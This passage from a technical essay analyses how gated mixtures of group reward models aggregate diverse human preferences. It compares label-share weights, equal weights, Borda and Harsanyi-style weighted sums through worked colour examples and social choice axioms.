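The smoothed maximum also depends on each reward's zero point, which comparisons alone cannot determine. Adding 1 to every reward in group 1 raises red to log(0.4e² + 0.6) = 1.27 and blue to log(0.4 + 0.6e) = 0.71. Red then leads, although the votes and weights are unchanged. A weighted sum does not have this problem, because adding a constant to one group's rewards changes every answer's total by the same amount.

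### Gates since 2025

Newer designs vary what the gate takes as input and how many components it uses at once. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) introduces BayesianRouter, which picks one reward model for each pair of answers according to how reliable each model is likely to be on that pair. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares trajectories of states and actions rather than texts. Its gate takes each trajectory as input, so two trajectories in one comparison can receive different weights.

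*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) kept MiCRo's architecture and changed its training objective. The sparse version rewards the gate for concentrating on few experts on each prompt, for using all experts equally across prompts, and for keeping the experts' judgements uncorrelated. On a dataset of Reddit posts, the experts came to match topics. The gate gave 97% of the weight to an expert on academic questions when the prompt was about electrons in an atomic shell, and 99% to one on professional advice when it was about a dispute with the neighbours over noise.

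### When a criterion counts as a voter

These gates mostly weigh topics, tasks and qualities of writing. This is true even in MiCRo's experiments, which used datasets with ratings on several attributes, turned each attribute's ratings into votes, and mixed the votes together. The "groups" that the heads could recover were therefore attributes such as correctness and verbosity.

The parts of social choice theory that concern only arithmetic apply to criteria as well as to voters. If every component ranks one answer above another, a sum with positive weights does too, whether the components represent people or qualities. Clones and irrelevant alternatives also raise the same issues in both cases. But arguments that depend on voters' status as people do not apply to criteria. Anonymity requires treating people equally, and there is no corresponding reason to treat verbosity and honesty alike.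 Winning on a majority of 19 criteria gives an answer no democratic legitimacy, since a designer could change the majority by listing helpfulness twice.

ArmoRM combines annotators' ratings on each criterion before its gate combines the criteria. If annotators disagree about which answer is more helpful, regression on their ratings fits the average rating, and the gate receives only that number, with no record of the disagreement.

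### Mixture likelihood pulls weights towards label shares

Suppose that the components are groups of people and that each group's reward reproduces its choice probabilities, p_k(a,b). If group k supplies a share s_k of the labels, the overall share of votes for a over b is Σ s_k p_k(a,b). *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes pooled preferences this way, with population shares as the weights. With gate weights g_k, the mixture predicts Σ g_k p_k(a,b). The likelihood is highest when predictions equal the observed shares, and setting g_k = s_k achieves this on every pair. No other weights do so unless a different mix of the groups would produce the same votes on every pair. With two groups, a single pair on which they differ is enough to determine the weights.

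The algorithm of Bohne and colleagues reaches this result step by step. For each vote, it computes how likely each group is to have cast it:

q_k = g_k σ_k / Σ g_j σ_j

where σ_k is group k's probability of casting that vote. It then moves the weights towards the average q_k. Take votes on red against blue, with both reward scales at 1 and two fifths of the votes from group 1. Members of group 1 pick red with probability 0.88 and members of group 2 with probability 0.27, so red receives 51% of the votes. Starting from equal weights, a vote for red comes from group 1 with probability 0.77, and a vote for blue with probability 0.14. The average is 0.51 × 0.77 + 0.49 × 0.14 = 0.46, so one step moves group 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.46. Repeating the step brings it to 0.4, where it stays.

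As with pooled fitting, these weights depend on the number of labels rather than the number of people. In HelpSteer2, one of the datasets that Shen and colleagues used, there were 6,724 training pairs for helpfulness and 2,168 for complexity. The team had dropped every pair with equal ratings, so these counts partly reflect how often raters scored the two answers equally. Under mixture likelihood, frequent ties alone can therefore lower an attribute's weight.

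The derivation also takes the groups as given, whereas MiCRo has to infer them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparisons do not in general determine the parts of such a mixture, although they almost always do for two groups and at least five answers. With n answers, two groups have 2(n − 1) unknown reward gaps, plus one unknown share. Four answers are too few because they give only six pairs for seven unknowns, while five give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

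Heads that share parameters across prompts can draw on more evidence than this count suggests, but plain votes don't show whether an annotator had a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers annotators who have no strict preference but must still pick an answer. Anonymous two-way votes cannot distinguish these forced picks from real disagreement, even with a better estimator. A learned "group" may therefore partly reflect annotators' indifference.

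### The entropy term pulls weights towards equality

MiCRo's second term changes the balance between large and small groups. For two groups and one pair of answers, let D be the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first answer, s the label share of group 1, g its weight and q the predicted vote share. Setting the derivative of the full loss to zero gives

D²(g − s)/(q(1 − q)) + α log(g/(1 − g)) = 0

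The first term is zero at g = s and the second at g = 1/2, so the solution lies between them. The first term shrinks with the square of D, so the solution moves closer to 1/2 as the two groups' choices become more alike. Suppose that group 1 supplies a tenth of the votes on red against blue, with both reward scales at 1. Then D = 0.61, and with α = 0.5 the solution is g = 0.33. Group 1 therefore receives a third of the weight, whereas it would receive a tenth under one vote per label and half under one vote per group.

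This calculation holds the group rewards fixed, but MiCRo trains them at the same time, which can undo the effect. If 40% of votes favour red and the weights are fixed at one half each, the loss is lowest for any two heads whose probabilities of choosing red average 0.4. One head might predict 0.8 and the other 0, when the true probabilities for the two groups are 1 and 0. The combined prediction matches the pooled vote, but the first head understates its group's preference for red. Equal weights give each group one vote only if each head matches its group's preferences.

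The audit by Wang, Mu and colleagues suggests that near-equal weights are common in practice. They measured the entropy of the gate's weights on a scale where 1 means all weights are equal. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on two groups would score 0.97. With five experts, MiCRo scored 1.000 and their sparse version scored 0.157. But a plain mixture without the entropy term scored 0.996, so the term cannot be the only cause of near-equal weights. In both near-equal models, the experts' judgments also had average correlations above 0.5, and weights matter little when the experts agree.

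### A gate trained on pooled votes imitates the pooled fit

ArmoRM's gate learns from comparisons that do not identify the annotator. Consider a single prompt, and assume that the gate can set its weights there freely. Write Δ_k for component k's reward gap between two answers, ΔR = Σ g_k Δ_k for the gated gap, and e = σ(βΔR) − p for the prediction error, where p is the share of votes for the first answer. The derivative of the loss with respect to g_k is

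β E[e Δ_k], averaged over pairs

The weights must sum to one, so at the optimum this derivative has the same value, μ, for every component with positive weight. If the values differed, moving weight from one component to another would lower the loss. The derivative with respect to β is E[e ΔR], which equals Σ g_k E[e Δ_k] = μ/β. Because β is free, this must be zero, so μ = 0 and

E[e Δ_k] = 0 for every component with positive weight

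The prediction errors are therefore uncorrelated with each active component's reward gaps. Pooled fitting satisfies a stronger condition: its errors average to zero for each answer, so they are uncorrelated with the gaps of any reward. The gate comes as close to the pooled fit as its components allow.

In the colour example, the mixture can match the pooled rewards exactly, up to a constant, if the two sets of rewards are treated as criteria with scale 1 and the five annotators vote without error. The pooled rewards are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Apart from the constant, they equal 0.62 times the first set plus 0.93 times the second. The gate therefore learns β = 1.55 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and red wins, as it does under Borda.

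These weights resemble label shares only at certain reward scales. If the first set of rewards doubles, the learned weights become 0.25 and 0.75, but the final ranking stays the same. A weight from such a gate is therefore meaningless without the scale of the reward it multiplies. If two components are exact opposites, even fixed scales do not determine the weights. On a pair where 60% of votes side with the second component, any weights that favour it fit equally well once β adjusts, including a weight of zero on the first.

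ArmoRM shares one β across all prompts, so μ is zero only on average over prompts. On a prompt where the gaps between the answers' gated scores are too large, the gate can shrink them by moving weight to an objective on which the answers score almost the same. Some of the gate's weights may therefore reflect how confident the prediction should be rather than which objectives matter for the prompt.

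*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measures an expert's influence on a comparison as its weight times its reward gap. An expert with weight 0.9 and a gap of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and a gap of 2 contributes 0.2. In one trained model, when each expert's examples were ranked by weight, the expert agreed with the full model's choice on 78% of the top-ranked examples. When they were ranked by contribution, it agreed on 93%.

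### Hedge finds the head that suits one user

MiCRo's second stage uses Hedge, an algorithm that shifts weight towards whichever predictors have recently done well. For each comparison it sets a target weight for each head,

target_k ∝ g_k exp(−L_k/τ)

where L_k is minus the log of the probability that head k gave to the user's actual choice. The gate then trains towards these targets. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the update almost winner-take-all. Suppose that a user picks red over blue and two heads agree, one with a reward gap of 2 and the other with a gap of 6. Their losses are 0.127 and 0.002. At τ = 0.001 the difference multiplies the second head's relative weight by e^124, so it takes practically everything.

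After training, the weights in a given context approximate how often each head was the best predictor. A head can get more weight by scoring two responses further apart as well as by ranking them correctly, because among the heads that rank them as the user does, the one with the largest gap has the lowest loss.

This is personalization rather than aggregation, because the weights reflect whom the current user resembles. Someone who matches group 1 should receive red, however small that group is. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, also fits weights to a single user's choices. In one version, each user's weights are the sum of a shared part and a personal deviation, and training penalizes the deviation. A user with few or no recorded choices therefore gets weights close to the shared part, which is fitted to all the training users, so the method still aggregates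 preferences for that user.

### Splitting a group in two

One way to test whether weights depend on people or on group labels is to split a group into two halves with the same preferences. The population has not changed, so the outcome should not change either.

Take the colour example with reward scales of 1 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 2, and split group 2.

| Weights | Group 1's weight | Red | Blue | Winner |
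|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shares, before the split | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Blue |
| Label shares, after the split | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Blue |
| Equal, before the split | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Red |
| Equal, after the split | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Blue |

Splitting group 2 into two identical halves doesn't change the winner if the weights are label shares, because each half supplies half the labels and their weights add up to group 2's original weight. The winner also stays the same if the gate is trained on pooled votes, since the gate's fit depends only on the total weight that identical components receive. If every component gets equal weight, the split doubles group 2's influence relative to group 1, and the winner changes from red to blue.

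The stronger MiCRo's entropy term is, the more a group's total weight depends on how many heads represent it. In the earlier case, where group 1 supplied a tenth of the labels, dividing the other group between two identical heads lowers group 1's weight from 0.33 to 0.24. The designer chooses the number of heads, so a group can be split this way by accident. Shen and colleagues trained ten heads on votes about nine attributes. Six of the ten scored below 40% on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy but did well on creativity, and three showed roughly the opposite pattern. Equal weights would give the six creative heads 60% of the total. The paper suggests merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. This leaves each side's influence unchanged if the merged head keeps the sum of the old weights, but the merged head's side loses influence if all heads are weighted equally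 again.

The extended Pareto axiom explains why label shares pass. It requires that if two separate coalitions each prefer a to b, their union does too, and that the union's preference is strict if either coalition's is. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, credit the axiom to Shapley and Shubik. They assume at least four people with sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, and one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, which gives all the utilities a common unit. They show that the rules satisfying the axiom are then exactly the weighted sums of individual utilities in which a person's positive weight may depend on who they are and what they prefer, but not on who else is in the coalition.

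A coalition's weight must then be the sum of its members' weights. If every member counts equally, groups are weighted by headcount, which matches label share when everyone labels equally often. Equal weights per group violate Extended Pareto. Take one member from each colour group, and suppose equal weights leave the pair tied between red and blue. Then add two more members of group 2, who both prefer blue. The axiom requires the four together to prefer blue, but the tie remains because neither group 2's reward nor its weight has changed.

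With label-share weights, merging groups that have different preferences can change which option comes first. Separate rewards for the two colour groups in the table put blue first. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to their combined votes puts red first, because red wins 46% of votes against blue and 78% against green, a total of 1.24, while blue wins 54% against red and 68% against green, a total of 1.22. The theorem assumes that a coalition's utility is a weighted average of its members' utilities, and a Bradley-Terry fit to a mixed group is not such an average. The result of a gated mixture therefore depends on where the designer or the training algorithm draws the boundaries between groups.

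### What the accuracy figures measure

Designers usually judge gates by how well they predict held-out preferences. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better, compared with 83.6 for a plain Bradley-Terry model of the same size. In 2024 this nearly matched the 89.3 scored by a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The gain came mostly from harder chat questions and reasoning, while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The main comparison has no version with fixed weights, so it cannot separate the gate's contribution from that of the ratings or the correction for verbosity.

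Bohne and colleagues compared learned weights with fixed ones, though only on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writing film reviews. Mix-DPO scored 0.654 for positive sentiment when it learned one set of weights for all prompts, and 0.646 when the weights were fixed at one third. Ordinary DPO scored 0.610 for sentiment but did best on informativeness, with 0.363 against 0.326 for the learned weights. Most of the change came from having several experts rather than from learning how to weight them.

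MiCRo raised average accuracy on HelpSteer2 from 76.3% for a single reward to 78.3%, but not on every attribute.

| Attribute | Training pairs | Single reward | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6,724 | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| Correctness | 6,298 | 66.9% | 71.4% |
| Verbosity | 4,584 | 88.2% | 85.1% |
| Coherence | 3,708 | 69.1% | 75.4% |
| Complexity | 2,168 | 79.1% | 76.3% |

On RPR, a dataset whose prompts state what the user cares about, average accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%, while accuracy on creativity fell from 68.1% to 62.9%. If the attributes were groups of people, some groups would have been served worse even though the average rose. Individual users can also be served worse. When Wang, Mu and colleagues adapted gates to single users in another dataset, accuracy rose by 2.5 points with their sparse experts but fell by 0.9 points with MiCRo's.

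High accuracy would not show that a gate is fair, even if no group's figure fell, because the most accurate gate can ignore some annotators entirely. Suppose the five annotators in the colour example vote on every pair without error, and a gate gives all its weight to group 2, ignoring the other two annotators. It ranks blue over red over green and predicts 60% of the votes on red against blue, 100% on red against green and 60% on blue against green. The average is 73%, the highest any single ranking can reach. Borda's ranking, which puts red first, reaches 67%.

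## Adding group rewards with fixed weights

For a single prompt, the gate's weights are fixed numbers, however the gate was trained. The gated reward R(y) = Σ g_k r_k(y) therefore ranks answers by a weighted sum of the group rewards. If those rewards are utilities, this is a weighted utilitarian rule.

With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the three colours have these scores:

R(red) = 0.4 s1

R(green) = −0.6 s2

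R(blue) = −0.4 s1 + 0.6 s2

Red beats blue when 0.8 s1 > 0.6 s2, or when s1/s2 is above 0.75. If both scales are 3, red scores 1.2 and blue 0.6. If s1 is 2 and s2 is 3, red scores 0.8 and blue 1.0, so blue wins. The weights and all five rankings are the same in both cases, so the change in reward scale is what changes the winner. Whether it makes sense to add the rewards therefore depends on what those scales measure.

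### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from premises about lotteries. A lottery here is a probability distribution over answers, which is what a language model produces anyway. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

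1. The collective ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. It is complete and transitive, mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses their order, and small enough changes in probability never overturn a strict preference.
2. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good collectively. If some individual also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better collectively.

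The first two premises allow rankings to be represented by numbers. A ranking that obeys the axioms has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, under which one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Probabilities determine the spacing of these utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least, and is indifferent between a strawberry and a 50–50 chance of a banana or a coconut. The strawberry's utility is then halfway between those of the banana and the coconut.

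The third premise makes collective utility a sum. Let d(y) be the change in the probability of answer y between two lotteries, so that the changes add up to zero. Individual k's expected utility changes by Σ u_k(y) d(y), and collective utility changes by Σ U(y) d(y). If the first change is zero for every individual, the premise makes the second zero too. In linear algebra, a linear function that is zero wherever several others are all zero must be a weighted sum of those others. Hence

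U(y) = Σ w_k u_k(y) + constant

If a change benefits individual 1 and leaves everyone else as well off, collective utility must rise. It rises by w_1 times that individual's gain, so w_1 is positive. Such a change exists unless individual 1's utility is a combination of the others' utilities, in which case several sets of weights fit. Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to 1, as a gate's weights do, without changing the ranking.

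Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a more intuitive proof, but it assumes that different people can receive different things, such as an apple for one and a coconut for another. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer doesn't meet this assumption, so the algebraic proof is the relevant one here. They also point out that Harsanyi's 1955 version used a weaker third premise, which applies only when everyone is indifferent. That version also yields a weighted sum, but its weights can be zero or negative.

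Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite the theorem as their reason for considering only weighted sums. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also arrive at a weighted sum, but without using lotteries. They require an aggregate to rank answers identically under every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant, so adding a constant to one group's rewards must not change the ranking. Under weak regularity conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this requirement, which rules out using the lowest group reward or the product of the group rewards. They assume that every group's choices depend on its rewards through the same known curve, and so take the scales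 of the rewards as given.

Some philosophers and economists reject the first premise. A weighted sum can never rank a lottery above both of its outcomes, so it cannot rank a coin toss between red and blue above both always answering red and always answering blue. Anyone who ranks the coin toss highest because it is fairer has to give up the axiom about mixing lotteries, at least for collective rankings.

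### Adding utilities and adding well-being

Amartya Sen objected that the theorem does not support utilitarianism even if its premises are true, and John Weymark later formalised the objection. Utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of lotteries, and the premises do not guarantee that equal steps in utility are equal steps in well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Total well-being is 10 whether two people have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has 0, but total utility is 4.47 with the equal split and 3.16 with the unequal one. Adding these utilities favours the equal split, so the theorem would support prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

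They reply that the theorem still links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. The square-root utility gives extra weight to the worse off and also makes each person averse to gambling with their own well-being. Someone who believes people should be neutral about such gambles can complete the argument for utilitarianism. That belief is hard to accept, because it implies that a 50–50 chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is as good as keeping what one has.

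Greaves argues that the dispute is largely about words. On this account, "well-being" had no single numerical scale before decision theory, and Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to give it one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that a defence by Broome and Risse points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but denies that it succeeds as a normative argument.

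Even if Greaves is right that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can be treated as welfare, we don't know that group rewards are utilities of that kind. Annotators choose between two definite answers, not between lotteries, and the fitted gaps between rewards come from how often they choose each answer. A group's reward could be a nonlinear function of its von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and still order every pair of answers correctly. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding utilities across groups, but it doesn't show that Bradley-Terry rewards are the right numbers to add.

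### What a reward scale measures

Comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant, and only if the answers are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any answer to any other. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites this condition. The added constant doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the answers.

The scale is not harmless. In the noise model behind Bradley-Terry, group k's reward is its utility divided by its noise, u_k/τ_k, so the gated reward is

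R(y) = Σ (g_k/τ_k) u_k(y)

A group's effective weight is therefore g_k/τ_k, so a group counts for more when it chooses more consistently. Suppose both colour groups have a utility gap of 1 between neighbouring colours. If they are equally noisy, s1/s2 is 1 and red wins. If group 1 is twice as noisy as group 2, s1/s2 is 0.5 and blue wins, even though both groups care about the outcome as much as before.

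Noise can come from haste, an unclear prompt or unfamiliarity with the language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a "rationality" parameter, which plays the role of 1/τ. It criticises them for using one number per person in all contexts, since someone may judge recipes reliably and legal advice poorly. In a gated sum, such a person would have more influence on recipes than on legal advice.

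Disagreement within a group also shrinks the scale of its reward. If 90% of a group prefers a to b, the fitted reward gap is ln 9, or 2.20. If 60% does, the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41, so at the same weight the divided group has 18% as much influence on this pair. Some reduction is reasonable, because opposing preferences partly cancel. But if all members cared equally, the average preference would be 0.2 of one member's in the divided group and 0.8 in the other, a ratio of 25%. The logarithm therefore favours cohesive groups more than averaging their members' utilities would.

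A unanimous group's rewards grow without limit, so the group decides the pair however small its weight. The penalty (λ/2) Σ r(y)² stops this growth, but λ then determines how large the rewards get. For a single pair with gap d, the rewards are d/2 and −d/2, and the penalty is λd²/4. Adding this to the loss log(1 + e^(−d)) and setting the derivative to zero gives σ(−d) = λd/2. The gap is 2.1 for λ = 0.1, 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and 5.8 for λ = 0.001. The votes are the same in all three cases, so the group's influence depends on a setting that the designer probably chose for other reasons.

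Annotators who understood this could exploit it. With s1 = 2 and s2 = 3, group 1 loses, but if its members hid their doubts and raised s1 to 2.5, red would win by 1.0 to 0.8. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a mechanism can remove the incentive to exaggerate by reducing each report to a direction on each question. Doing so also discards the size of each report, which a weighted sum is meant to use.

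Rescaling every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 removes the influence of consistency, but it brings back pooled fitting's dependence on losing answers. In the colour example, red now scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and blue scores 0.6, so red wins whatever the original scale of each group's rewards. If green is removed from the list, both groups' ranges run from red to blue, so red scores 0.4, blue scores 0.6, and blue wins.

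Francis Edgeworth treated people's raw scales as comparable in the 19th century, when he proposed measuring pleasure in just-noticeable differences. A Bradley-Terry gap of 1 is a similar unit because it always means a 73% chance of choosing the better answer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Edgeworth's method assumes a noticeable step is worth the same to everyone, so a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same improvement. Similarly, a more discerning annotator gets larger reward gaps, and therefore more influence when the rewards are added. That may be useful for pooling expert judgements of quality, but it is a poor way to divide influence among people who want different things.

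### How the sum differs from Borda

Pooled fitting also adds up group rewards, but it compresses them first, just as it compresses individual utilities. Write ℓ_k for group k's label share and suppose that each group follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Averaging the vote shares over opponents z gives

Borda(y) = Σ ℓ_k h_k(r_k(y)), where h_k(t) = E[σ(t − r_k(z))]

Each h_k is an increasing curve that stays between 0 and 1. The gated reward has the same form, with g_k in place of ℓ_k and the reward itself in place of h_k.

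For the colours, the comparison takes one line for each answer. Let H(s) = σ(s) + σ(2s) − 1, which rises from 0 towards 1 as s grows. When group 1 has label share 0.4, adding up each colour's chances of beating the other two gives

red: 1 + 0.4 H(s1)

green: 1 − 0.6 H(s2)

blue: 1 − 0.4 H(s1) + 0.6 H(s2)

Apart from the added 1, these are the gated scores with each scale s replaced by H(s). Pooled fitting therefore picks red when H(s1)/H(s2) is above 0.75, while the gate picks red when s1/s2 is above 0.75.

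| s1 | s2 | Gated reward of red | Gated reward of blue | Pooled wins of red | Pooled wins of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.166 | 1.176 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.345 | 1.225 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.380 | 1.190 |

The two methods disagree in the middle row. Group 2's larger scale is enough to win under the gate, but pooling almost erases the difference in scale, since H(2) is 0.86 and H(3) is 0.95. Once s1 exceeds about 1.42, H(s1) is above 0.75 and red wins the pooled vote however consistent group 2 is.

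The rankings agree when reward differences are small and the weights equal the label shares. Near zero, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, and the error is at most |t|³/48. Let M be the largest gap that any group has between two answers, and ΔR the difference between the gated rewards of y and y′. Subtracting one Borda score from the other gives

Borda(y) − Borda(y′) = ΔR/4 + error, with |error| ≤ M³/24

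The two methods must therefore order a pair the same way if its gated rewards differ by more than M³/6. With M = 0.5, they can disagree only on pairs whose gated rewards are within 0.021 of each other. With M = 3, the bound is 4.5, but gated rewards can differ by at most 3, so it doesn't rule out disagreement on any pair.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which divisive answers get the highest total reward. Three equally common types of user judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. The average reward is 1.33 for long and for short, and 1 for medium, but medium has the highest Borda score, at 0.503 against 0.498 for the other two.

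They criticise Borda here for promoting mediocrity. But the sum's result depends on two gaps of 4, and a gap of 4 means only that a group makes the same choice 98% of the time. The group could care strongly, or it could have a mild preference that is easy to apply. If the preference is mild, the medium summary may well be better.

Their real-world case comes from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The team estimated rewards for Republicans (45% of the sample), Democrats (48%) and everyone else. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, while Borda chose the third of the four options, which none of the three groups ranked first. A modest change in how often each option appeared as an opponent also changed Borda's winner, but such a change cannot affect the winner by average reward. The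 example shows that the rules can disagree on real opinions, but the team selected it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often they disagree.

### Which axioms the sum satisfies

Unanimity holds among the group models, even when some groups are indifferent, because combining any components with positive weights preserves it. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so unanimity still holds when the rewards are restricted to linear functions of an answer's features. Ge and colleagues found violations in linear reward models, but these come from fitting one reward to conflicting votes, not from adding rewards that have already been fitted.

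Such a violation can still occur inside a group. If each group contains the same mix of annotators as in the example by Ge and colleagues, every group reward ranks c above c′ although every annotator prefers c′. No choice of gate weights can correct this error, because all the group rewards share the same wrong ranking.

The verbosity correction in Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM breaks unanimity in another way. Suppose the gate puts all its weight on helpfulness, with a correction of 0.5. An answer rated 0.1 higher than its rival on helpfulness and 1 higher on verbosity then scores 0.4 lower overall (0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4), even though both its original ratings are higher. This fits Harsanyi's 1955 version, which allows negative weights, but not the stronger version above.

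The sum is not Condorcet consistent. With both scales at 3, blue wins 57% of votes against red and 62% against green, yet red has a higher gated reward than blue. Utilitarians normally defend such results by arguing that a minority with a lot at stake should sometimes prevail. That defence is weaker here, because the scales don't measure who has more at stake.

The weighted sum satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the ballots are reward numbers, but not if they are rankings. For given reward numbers, R(red) − R(blue) contains no term for green, so the weaker, numerical form of the axiom holds. Arrow's form fails because raising s1 from 2 to 3 reverses the order of red and blue without changing anyone's ranking. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use rankings alone, so it does not apply to the sum.

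Refitting the rewards after the list changes can make even the numerical form fail. A uniform group, whose members all share the same Bradley-Terry rewards, keeps its gap between red and blue when green leaves the list. A mixed group may not, because its reward is a pooled fit and so depends on the losing answers. Similarly, paraphrases leave the sum of uniform groups' rewards unchanged, but they can shift the rewards of mixed groups and so change the winner.

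Anonymity among annotators requires comparable scales as well as weights proportional to group size. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, if s1 is 3 and s2 is 2, moving a colour up one place adds 0.6 to its score in a group 1 member's ranking but only 0.4 in a group 2 member's. Harsanyi's premises do not prevent this, because multiplying someone's utility by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged. Greaves therefore accepts that the theorem yields only weighted utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying that principle requires comparing levels between people, which separately fitted rewards do not allow.

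### When data can reveal average utility

The main argument for fitting group rewards and adding them is that pooled votes don't determine which answer has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example of groups with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, if the weights are population shares and everyone's noise is 1, a has the higher average utility but gets 48.3% of the votes. If everyone instead had a utility gap of 0.07 in favour of b, a would get the same share of the votes, but b would have the higher average utility.

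If only rankings are available, Borda is a reasonable guess. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues show that Borda maximises expected total utility when people's utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution. But on some profiles, even the best randomised rule using only rankings can fall short of the highest possible total utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers.

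Records that link several comparisons to one person or group contain more information than unlinked comparisons. Shirali and colleagues improve on standard direct preference optimisation by pairing each comparison with another from the same annotator, which allows an approximate correction for disagreement. If every type of user labels every pair, their method can learn the best policy for the average reward, but its loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no direct loss of this kind can use the remaining pairs and still learn that policy. Using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type, as in a gated mixture.

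Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when each person repeats the same comparison d times. One of their estimators takes the number of wins W and computes H_W − H_(d−W), where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If the person picks the first answer with probability p, and noise is 1, the estimator's average value is

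Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, summed from k = 1 to d

As d grows, this sum approaches ln(p/(1 − p)), the person's true utility gap. With d = 1, it is 2p − 1, the vote margin. For someone with a true gap of 2, the average estimate is 0.76 after one comparison, 1.63 after five and 1.87 after ten. Repeated comparisons therefore gradually undo the compression that separates Borda from average utility.

The number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the method must detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. A simpler method, which clips each estimate to the possible range and then averages, needs repeats in proportion to 1/Δ² because cutting off high estimates biases the average. Existing data falls well short of even a handful of repeats. LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes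 from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. The analysis also treats repeated choices as independent, but a person asked the same question ten times may remember their first answer.

Response times may reduce the need for repeats. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a psychological model that predicts both which answer a person picks and how long they take to choose. Quick choices tend to indicate large utility gaps, so response times add information about preference strength that a single vote lacks.

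Group labels matter too, because votes may not reveal which voters belong to the same group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise votes from a mixed population do not identify its hidden types, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. There is an exception for two groups and at least five answers, but it assumes that each group follows Bradley-Terry exactly. A gate that uses inferred groups may therefore add up rewards that don't belong to any actual group.

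All the positive results about average utility also assume that annotators' utility scales are comparable. Aiyer and Shao assume the noise level is known and the same for everyone, and the response-time model gives all annotators the same decision threshold, which amounts to the same assumption. Choices can't confirm this assumption, because they identify only utility divided by noise, and linked comparisons recover the average of that ratio. Group rewards contain strictly more information than pooled votes, but designers still need a justification other than choice data for treating the average ratio as average utility.

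### The trained model is a geometric mean

Suppose that a developer trains a separate language model on each group's reward, all from the same starting model π_base and with the same β. At the exact optimum, group k's model is

π_k(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r_k(y))

Training on the gated reward instead gives π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β Σ g_k r_k(y)). Because the weights sum to one, π_base(y) is the product of the terms π_base(y)^(g_k). Each of these can join its own group's exponential, so

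π(y) ∝ Π π_k(y)^(g_k)

where Π denotes the product over the groups. The trained model is a weighted geometric mean of the group models, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one.

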